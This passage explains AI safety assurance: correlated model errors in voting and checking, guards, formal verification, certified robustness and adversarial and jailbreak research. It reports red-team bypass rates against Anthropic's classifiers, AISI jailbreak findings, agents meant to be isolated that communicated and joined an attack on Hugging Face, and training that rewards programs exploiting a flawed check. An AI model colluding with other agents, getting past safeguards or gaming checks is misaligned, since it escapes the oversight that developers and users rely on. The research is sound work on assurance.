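This was a single task with a precise specification, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. Voting raised the share of correct results from 88% to 90% with three programs and 91% with five, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter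 of the possible gain.

Changing the prompt made very little difference. The programs' failures were also more correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup would be most useful. The most reliable pair of models got 97% of problems right, while the better of the two got 98% on its own. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, but their contest problems were short and well specified, so they were probably a more favorable test of redundancy than most real software would be.

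### Do different models make different mistakes?

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes outside coding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

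Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some of that agreement may have nothing to do with how the models were made. People also tend to pick the most plausible wrong option, and if the answer key contains a mistake, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. But Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same underlying design, which the wording of the questions cannot explain.

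The most worrying result for safety is that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. A developer who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones will see fewer mistakes, but the second model will catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes than the improvement in accuracy suggests.

Voting among models failed to beat the best single model on a benchmark of Colombian law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, including many that the majority got wrong. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

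Part of the problem is that the weakest models, which scored below 60%, had the same vote as the strongest. But this does not fully explain the result, because the 15 models averaged about 75%, and a majority would have been right on about 98% of questions if the models' errors had been independent. The vote still beat the average model by nearly ten percentage points, so it can help someone who does not know which model is best.

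Choosing voting models that write differently from one another may help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a file-compression program could compress pairs of their answers together, since answers with similar structure compress better as a pair. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random groups of similar ability. That is a useful gain for a method that needs little computation, but most of the shared errors remain.

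### Models that check other models

Developers more often use a second model to check the first than to vote with it. The checker may review code, grade answers or watch an agent for signs of misconduct. An error that both models share is especially harmful in this setup because the checker approves it. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

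Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the arithmetic for one model that writes code and another that reviews it:

chance that a flaw escapes = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the writer makes the most mistakes on the same tasks where the reviewer misses the most. Suppose the writer leaves a flaw in 10% of programs and the reviewer misses 10% of flaws. Multiplying these rates gives an escape rate of 1%. But if half the tasks are easy, with both rates at 2%, and half are hard, with both at 18%, the averages are still 10% and flaws escape in 1.64% of programs. This happens even if the only thing the two models share is that they do worse on the same tasks. If they were also trained on the same data, the covariance is likely to be larger.

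Developers can measure the effect by comparing how often the reviewer misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else has planted. A reviewer that misses 20% of the writer's flaws but only 5% of the planted ones misses the writer's flaws four times as often as a test with planted flaws would suggest. This comparison is a better guide than whether the two models come from different companies, because rival companies train on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet made this measurement across a whole chain of models that write, defend and attack the same software.

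People can give a more independent judgement, but they share biases with one another, and a reviewer who sees the model's judgement first is no longer independent of it. A company that wants an independent second opinion should ask for the reviewer's judgement before showing them the model's.

Unlike valves and sensors, AI agents can also lose their independence by communicating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated and acted jointly during a test. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In such a case, treating the agents' failures as independent would greatly underestimate the chance that they fail together.

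### Guards, and when checking is easier than doing

A guard can avoid many of these shared errors because it works completely differently from the component it checks. It only has to recognise actions it must block, not do the component's job.

An AI agent that pays a company's invoices has to judge which ones are genuine, but a few lines of ordinary code can block any payment above £10,000 or to an account that is not on an approved list. The code is not trained on the agent's data, so it does not inherit the agent's blind spots, and a cleverly worded invoice cannot bypass its rules. A person can read all of the code, and engineers may be able to prove mathematically that it enforces them correctly.

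Independent checks work wherever checking a result is much easier than producing it. Finding a security flaw in a large program is hard, but an agent that claims to have found one can supply an input that crashes the program, and anyone can test that input. The agent must also be unable to bypass the check, since a payment limit is useless if the agent can reach the bank by another route.

A guard protects only against what its rules cover. If the agent attempts a harmful payment once in 1,000 tasks, and the guard fails to stop one in 1,000 of those, a harmful payment gets through once in a million tasks. But perhaps a tenth of the harmful payments are small sums to approved suppliers for goods that never arrived. The guard has no rule against these, so harmful payments get through about once in 10,000 tasks. Better code would not help, because the rule is missing from the specification,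 and an attacker who learns the rules will try payments they don't cover.

For some of the most serious risks, nobody knows of a simple check. To judge whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon, or whether a long code change contains a deliberate weakness, the checker needs much of the knowledge used to produce it. Developers then use another language model as the checker, which brings back the problem of shared errors. Legal advice also lacks a simple check. In a sample of the free-text answers that Manrique and colleagues collected, only about half of the legal rules that the models cited were correct. A simple program could catch invented laws by looking up whether each cited law exists, but it could not tell whether a real law supports the argument.

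When a guard cannot evaluate an action, it may still limit the consequences. It can keep deleted files for 30 days, cap the number of customers who receive a new version on the first day, or deny the agent access to systems its task does not require. It can also stop the agent, but that helps only if there is a safe state to return to. A railway can stop its trains by turning the signals red, but an agent that stops halfway through an update may leave a hospital's records unusable, and stopping an agent cannot recall information it has already leaked.

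## Can safety be proved instead of tested?

Even if a payment guard has only a few lines of code, nobody could test it on every payment it might receive. Engineers can instead use formal verification, which means writing the required behaviour in mathematical form and proving that the program always shows it. For example, they can prove that the guard never approves a payment above its limit. The proof covers every possible input, including one chosen by an attacker, whereas some doubt about the next input would remain even after ten million passed tests.

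### What a proof establishes

A formal proof about software shows that the program satisfies a specification *S* in every run that a model *M* of its surroundings allows. For the payment guard, *S* might be "an approved payment is never above £10,000". *M* would describe the processor that runs the code and the format of incoming amounts.

Proof is the strongest form of verification, but it does not validate *M* or *S*, so the company can still lose £60,000 even if the proof is correct. If the guard expects amounts in pence and an upgraded payment system starts sending them in pounds, *M* no longer matches the real surroundings, and the guard reads £60,000 as £600 and approves it. The agent may also split the sum into ten payments of £6,000, which *S* permits.

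Engineers write such proofs in a proof assistant like Rocq, Lean or Isabelle, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. This suits language models well. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a model invents nonsense, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### seL4: 20 person-years for one kernel

seL4 is the core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart and controls their access to memory. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C code always behave as a more abstract specification requires. Earlier testing and use had turned up 16 bugs in the code, and the verification turned up another 144.

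The result has stood up well in practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components, including seL4, withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter.

Klein and colleagues assumed in their proof that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that extract secrets from a processor partly by measuring how long its operations take. The proof did not rule out these attacks because its model of the hardware did not include timing.

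The other drawback was the labor required, which Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts at 20 person-years for seL4.

### 123 libraries in a few weeks

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that the model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries over a few weeks. They started from existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds many random inputs into a library at a particular entry point to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how they turned the expected result of each test into a property of the compiled program: for any input under 64 MB, it exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzz test could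 try more than a tiny fraction of them.

Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they total about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, but people do have to read the specifications and the models of the processor and Linux, because Rocq's kernel cannot check whether those are right.

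Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The proofs apply to single-threaded programs with all their code in one file and a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor. Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover an entire Linux process running a common kind of x86 program.

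Not crashing is also a weak property, since an image decoder that returned a black square for every file would satisfy it. The seL4 proof established that the kernel does its job correctly, so comparing its 20 person-years with a few weeks exaggerates how much the effort has fallen. In another Anthropic result, which is closer to the seL4 proof, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format.

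Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and verified it by proving that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. But the description could itself have been wrong. To validate it, the researchers tested the new interpreter against the standard one on 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so programs all involved known edge cases.

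In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was too expensive for most production use. By September, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) were arguing in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck had moved to writing the specification and choosing the right model. They work for a company that sells such expertise, but the Python example supports their argument. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but is not much reassured when someone says a system has been "formally verified", because people mean such different things by it.

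### Proofs about the software around a model

An AI agent consists largely of ordinary software, such as the program that passes its commands to other tools, the permission system, and the sandbox that confines it to part of a computer. Developers can now hope to prove useful properties of all of these, such as that no sequence of commands lets the agent read a file outside its own folder. Such a proof does not depend on the agent's goals or abilities, so it is one of the few safeguards that do not weaken as models improve, provided that its assumptions about the surrounding system are correct.

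A proof that an agent is confined does not cover harm that the agent can do within its permissions. A perfectly confined agent can still write a flawed medical summary in its own folder, and a doctor may act on it. To rule out such harm, someone would have to prove something about the trained model itself.

### Local robustness

Most proofs about neural networks concern a property called local robustness. Suppose a classifier gives each label *c* a score *f_c*(*x*) for an image *x* and picks the label with the highest score. It is robust around a particular image *x*₀, with label *y*, if

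*f_y*(*x*) > *f_c*(*x*) for every other label *c* and every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The last condition means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. In other words, no change that small can alter the label.

Nobody can try every such image, so verifiers calculate ranges instead. In a method called bound propagation, they start with the range of each pixel and work out, layer by layer, what range each neuron's output could have. If the lowest possible score for the right label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the property holds.

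The ranges tend to come out too wide. Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two neurons, *a* = max(0, 2*x*) and *b* = max(0, *x* + 1). Its output is *b* − *a* + 1.5, and the verifier has to show that this is always positive. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 2, so the lowest output appears to be 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5, and the proof fails. But *b* is 0 only when *x* is −1, and *a* is 2 only when *x* is 1, so the two can't happen together and the true minimum is 1.5.

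A verifier can recover by splitting the problem into two cases. For *x* below 0, *a* is always 0 and the output is at least 1.5. For *x* above 0, *b* is at least 1 and the output is at least 0.5. The output is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. This method is called branch and bound, and it takes a lot of computation. A network with 300 neurons that each switch on or off could need up to 2^300 cases, although good tools avoid nearly all of them.

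### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Research groups compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 sets of problems, each limited to six hours of computing. A set of 100 problems therefore allowed an average of at most 3.6 minutes per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

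One set used the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, which have 300 neurons each. Another used VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million adjustable values. Even a small language model such as Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 60 times as many, and the largest have far more. The leading tools accept transformers, the type of network behind language models, but that does not mean they can prove anything about a network of that size. Kaulen and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem despite years of effort.

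The scoring also reflects some doubt about the tools. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one lost 150. If a tool reports that a property fails, the organisers can check by running its counterexample through the network. They have no equally simple way to check a report that a property holds, because the competition does not require a proof that a small kernel could check.

### Randomised smoothing

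*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a way to get guarantees for much larger classifiers without analysing their internal workings. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the "smoothed" classifier, and not to the original network.

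Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p_A* the probability of the most common label and *p_B* that of the runner-up. No change smaller than *R* can alter the smoothed label, where

*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a label with a large majority in one must still be the most common label in the other.

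Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat". The runner-up can have at most 10%. Then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The radius grows with the majority, and has no upper limit as the share approaches 100%:

| Share of noisy copies labelled "cat" | Guaranteed radius *R* |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
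| 99.9% | 1.55 |

The true share is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image. Even if all the copies are labelled "cat", this establishes with 99.9% confidence only that the share is above about 99.993%, by the same reasoning as the 3/*N* rule for clean test records. That caps the radius at 1.9. More noise would raise the cap but make the images harder to recognise.

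On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier provably classified 49% of images correctly under any change smaller than 0.5. Such changes are tiny, since a change of 0.5 spread evenly over a typical colour image of 224 by 224 pixels moves each colour value by less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels.

### From pixels to harmful answers

A robustness guarantee establishes that a model's answer stays the same when a given input changes slightly, but not that the answer is acceptable. For example, a language model that explained how to make a nerve agent no matter how a user punctuated the request would be perfectly robust on that question.

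Distance is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Deleting "never" from "never mix these two cleaners" changes one word and makes the advice dangerous, while a complete rewording may preserve the meaning. People who want a harmful answer can also rewrite their whole request. Any useful guarantee would need a mathematical definition of "harmful", which nobody has.

Some researchers let a second model define what counts as harmful. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who adds up to *d* meaningless pieces of text to the end of a harmful request. Their method removes the last piece, then the last two, and so on up to *d*, and gives every shortened version to a safety filter. One of these versions must be the original request, so the attack fails if the filter recognises that request as harmful. The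 proof is correct, but it covers only this kind of attack and relies on the filter to judge the original request correctly.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose to apply proof to what an AI system does in the world. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
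- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can check that the system meets the specification, given the world model

In the "gatekeeper" version, an untrusted AI proposes a plan, such as a schedule for a power grid, together with a proof that the plan is safe. A simple program checks the proof, without having to analyse a giant neural network, and lets the plan go ahead only if the proof is valid. The program is a guard whose rules refer to consequences instead of particular actions.

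The guarantee also does not have to be absolute. Ammann gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

### The missing steps and the physical world

Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system, roughly the description of the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It omits hazard analysis and requirements validation, where they believe aviation's failures begin. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX would probably have passed verification, because an engineer could have proved it safe in a world model where pilots correct mistakes at once.

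Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols and that the physical world is too complex to capture in symbols. One proposal is to build DNA synthesis machines that provably will not produce a dangerous virus. The proof would require a model of what any DNA sequence does inside a human body, and measurements of the body that nobody can take. Dickson also doubts that AI will improve such models in time. Claude can now write proofs about software quickly, but this does not settle whether AI can model the body well enough, because a program's instructions are fully known, unlike the state of a human body.

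Supporters reply that a world model need not be exact, because it can cover every outcome that the evidence allows, much as a bridge designer plans for the heaviest plausible load without predicting each lorry. Ammann also proposes a monitor that would compare the model with what happens and hand over to a backup controller when the two differ.

These replies are convincing for a power grid, which has known physics, steady measurements and a backup. They are much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its advice. Even a narrow model takes a lot of work to build. One team in the UK programme interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry before modelling its supply chains, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

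Simple arithmetic supports Bloomfield and Rushby's emphasis on validation:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the world model is right + chance that it is wrong

If a proof limits the first term to one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the total limit is still about 1%, and a better proof would not reduce it.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple had a chance to try the idea as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme began in 2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

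In November 2025 the programme cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained to ARIA (2025) that general models would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser.

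The change was a response to fast progress in AI, not to a failed proof. ARIA had also hoped that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, and it acknowledges that this hope turned out to be false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now mainly supports proofs about the software that AI writes, where formal methods are strongest, and has put off the harder problem of proving that an AI's actions in the world are safe.

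Its current plans address part of the validation gap. They include tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases in a specification, because, as Ammann observes, people must rely more on specifications as machines take over the proofs. If an AI also drafts the specification, a checker will catch any false step in its proof but not a requirement the AI left out.

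## What has research on adversarial attacks taught?

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large model behaves under attack, so researchers mostly learn this by attacking it. They have been attacking models for more than a decade, starting with image classifiers, and have learned the most from defences that failed.

### Images that fool a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly by changing the picture so slightly that people would hardly see a difference. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The method worked on every network and every image they tried.

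Adversarial inputs are hard to find by accident. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, a neural network still labeled 51% correctly. It labeled none correctly when the changes were designed to fool it, even though those changes were about a sixteenth as large.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that small changes to an input can fool a network mainly because networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. In a linear model that weights them equally, random changes mostly cancel out, but changes of the same size that all push the score in one direction have an effect roughly 390 times as large. Theorists are still working on the question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from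 Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the weakness is normal for the usual type of image classifier.

An image altered to fool one network often fools others. In one test by Szegedy and colleagues, digits altered this way also misled a second, smaller network 20% of the time, while random noise about one and a half times as strong never did. This was an early sign that separately trained models share weaknesses.

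### Training against an attacker

The obvious remedy is to put altered images in the training data with their correct labels, which researchers call adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed its aim in one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

- *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label.
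- δ is the attacker's change to the image, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. For example, *S* might allow each colour value to move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.
- *L* is the training loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is.
- θ stands for all the network's adjustable values.
- E means the average over all images.

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the most damaging permitted change to each image. In the outer part, the developer adjusts the network so that even those changes do little damage. In practice, a program searches for a damaging change to each training image, trains the network on the changed image, and repeats this throughout training.

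If the loss is small for the worst change in *S*, it is small for every change in *S*, including ones that nobody has thought of. But the program may miss the worst change when it searches for it. Mądry and colleagues tested how well the search works by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches all ended at similar losses, which suggests that they came close to the maximum, although an isolated, much worse change could still exist.

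Under the strongest attack the researchers tried, their network correctly classified 46% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

Other researchers soon proposed defences that seemed to do better. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven made the standard search for adversarial examples fail but did not remove the examples. When Athalye and colleagues adapted their attack to each of these defences, six failed completely and one failed partly. Used on their own, the six left the classifier with an accuracy of 9% or less. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues' version kept accuracy at 47%, about what they had reported.

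Researchers responded by testing more carefully. The share of new defences that their inventors had tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then audited 13 defences from the top conferences and defeated them all. Most added no robustness. The auditors needed no new tools, and the inventors acknowledged the results, apart from one team that did not reply.

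Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, 13 failures out of 13 would be compatible with about a fifth of such defences being sound. The more useful finding is that many inventors had missed the problems because they tested with an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own. No single attack would have beaten all 13, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of test.

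### Where image classifiers stand now

RobustBench, a public benchmark, tries to separate real progress from overestimates in a field with more than 3,000 papers. It runs the same set of attacks on every model and also records any lower result from an adaptive attack. Its RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, includes these results:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
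|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial, best entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model has almost closed the gap on unaltered images, but it still misclassifies about one image in four under attack. Its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the data set's 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories, the best model on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of images correctly when they are unaltered and 42.66% under attack.

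Adaptive attacks still change the ranking. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% against the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but an adaptive attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

Research on adversarial attacks has made slow but real progress on a narrow problem. Adversarial training has held up under repeated audits, partly because Mądry and colleagues stated exactly which changes to an input they meant to resist, so others could test the claim.

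### How to test a defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) draws on these failures to set out a method for evaluating defences. It recommends that researchers who propose a defence begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, critics can dismiss any defence by imagining an all-powerful attacker, and its inventors can call every successful attack unfair.

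For a filter that stops a chatbot from helping with chemical weapons, a threat model might read as follows:

- **Goal:** detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.
- **Knowledge:** how the filter works and how its developers trained it, but not its exact internal values.
- **Budget:** 100 hours and 50,000 queries.

Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system.

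The testers must then try as hard as they can to defeat the defence. They should report the worst case as well as the average, because the two can differ greatly. Suppose ten testers attack the chatbot's filter, and nine get no answers while the tenth gets all eight. The average success rate is 10%, but if the tenth tester's method would work for anyone who read about it, the filter offers little protection once the method is public.

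A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, while a failed attack shows only that the testers did not find one within their budget. The 73.71% robust accuracy reported by RobustBench is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness, and a better attack could lower it.

### What changes with language models

By this standard, research on attacks against language models is doing poorly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and measure.

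For images, the set *S* limits the attacker to small changes, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog would not reveal an error in the model. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent however the user asks, so for language models *S* contains every possible text. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can also retrain it.

The inner search is harder for text too. A program can adjust a pixel value slightly and see whether the loss rises, but there is nothing halfway between one word and the next. Automatic searches over text were often not much better than random guessing, and Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still found the strongest attacks. Adversarial training relies on an effective automatic search. Without one, developers can train a model to resist the attacks they know about, but they cannot generate something close to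 the worst case on demand.

*L* is the hardest part to replace, because nobody has a formula for harm. Testers usually ask another language model to judge the answers, so a defence that resembles the judge may score very well while missing the same things the judge misses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which presents Anthropic's filters against misuse, narrows the question by giving the judge a list of topics that a useful answer would have to cover and the number it must cover to count as harmful. This makes the results easier to compare, but a model still has to recognise the topics.

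In computer security, the same answer may be harmful or harmless depending on who receives it. Anthropic points out that professionals testing a client's defences do many of the same things as criminals, and that the difference is who they are and what they have permission to do. It decided to block requests for help with these activities in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, until it can better identify legitimate users. People also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have got past the model's safeguards soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real bypass.

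Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism. One is that the old problem was clear only because it was artificial, since real attackers were never limited to small changes. Another is that refusing may be easier than classifying: a model must tell cats from guacamole in every picture, but it only has to avoid giving bomb instructions. They answer that the same instructions can take so many forms that it is very hard to check that a model never gives them. They also accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

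### How well current safeguards work

Companies now rely heavily on classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and stop it if it turns dangerous. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid testers to seek detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a bypass as serious if one method got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's answer when scored on the judge's checklist.

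| Safeguard | Queries by testers | Serious bypasses | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that sees both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The later designs look twice as good, but the counts are small. If the first two designs were equally strong, a gap this large in favour of the second would still appear about a quarter of the time. The time testers needed also suggests that the second design is stronger. Four methods got the first design to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one method did so with the second design, and it took 100 hours.

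The final version adds a check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced that activity. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester got detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that the design resists attackers with similar skills and resources, but weaker evidence that it resists better ones. The paid testers also failed to fully defeat the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme did so with considerable effort.

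The reductions in computation and in disruption to ordinary traffic are clearer, and they make the safeguard much easier to leave switched on. Anthropic's original classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The final version flagged 0.05% and needs less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier in the table.

Anthropic has also changed how it handles requests that its classifiers flag as risky. In Fable 5, a weaker model takes over flagged cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as the weaker model on those tasks. The company sells the same underlying model with fewer restrictions under the name Mythos. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal and that they sometimes block harmless requests.

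The news aggregator ThreatCluster lists a 1 July report that Fable 5 had become available again with a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to get past it. Even if that figure is right, it is an average. An attacker with a 1% chance on each independent try would probably succeed within 70 tries, and one with a reliable method would need fewer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the effort required had grown. Its experts needed ten minutes against one leading model and more than seven hours against another released six months later. This comparison covers only two systems and only biological misuse.

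Protection also varied within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's staff, mentions a model that withstood attack for about five hours on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

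These results fit both the pessimists' and the companies' arguments. Attackers must now work much harder in the areas that companies defend best, which may stop amateurs and gives others time to prepare. But no company has shown that its safeguards would stop a determined expert. Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that defeats even the best-defended systems.

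None of these classifiers protects a model whose weights are public, because anyone running the model can switch them off. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. The AI Security Institute tested this on open protein models in October 2026 and found that it removed the targeted abilities and preserved others, but that further training might restore the removed abilities.

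### Can a model be the attacker?

The attackers discussed so far have been people, but some researchers think the same work also helps with misalignment, where a model pursues an objective that its developers did not intend. They argue that optimisation works like an attacker even if nobody means any harm. Mądry and colleagues' formula includes a search for the input that does the most damage. Ordinary training similarly searches for the behaviour that gets the highest score, and if the scoring is flawed, that behaviour may be one that exploits the flaw.

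Suppose an automatic check wrongly passes one flawed program in 1,000. If a model writes 3,000 different flawed programs during training, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. Training then rewards whatever that program did, so the model produces far more flaws of the kind the check misses, even though no one planned an attack.

The opposing view is that worst-case inputs are rare unless someone looks for them. Szegedy and colleagues' tests on digits support this, since heavy random noise did much less damage than a tiny designed change. A self-driving car is unlikely to encounter the exact pattern of pixels that would make its vision system fail. On this view, studying such patterns takes effort away from work on the ordinary failures that hurt people.

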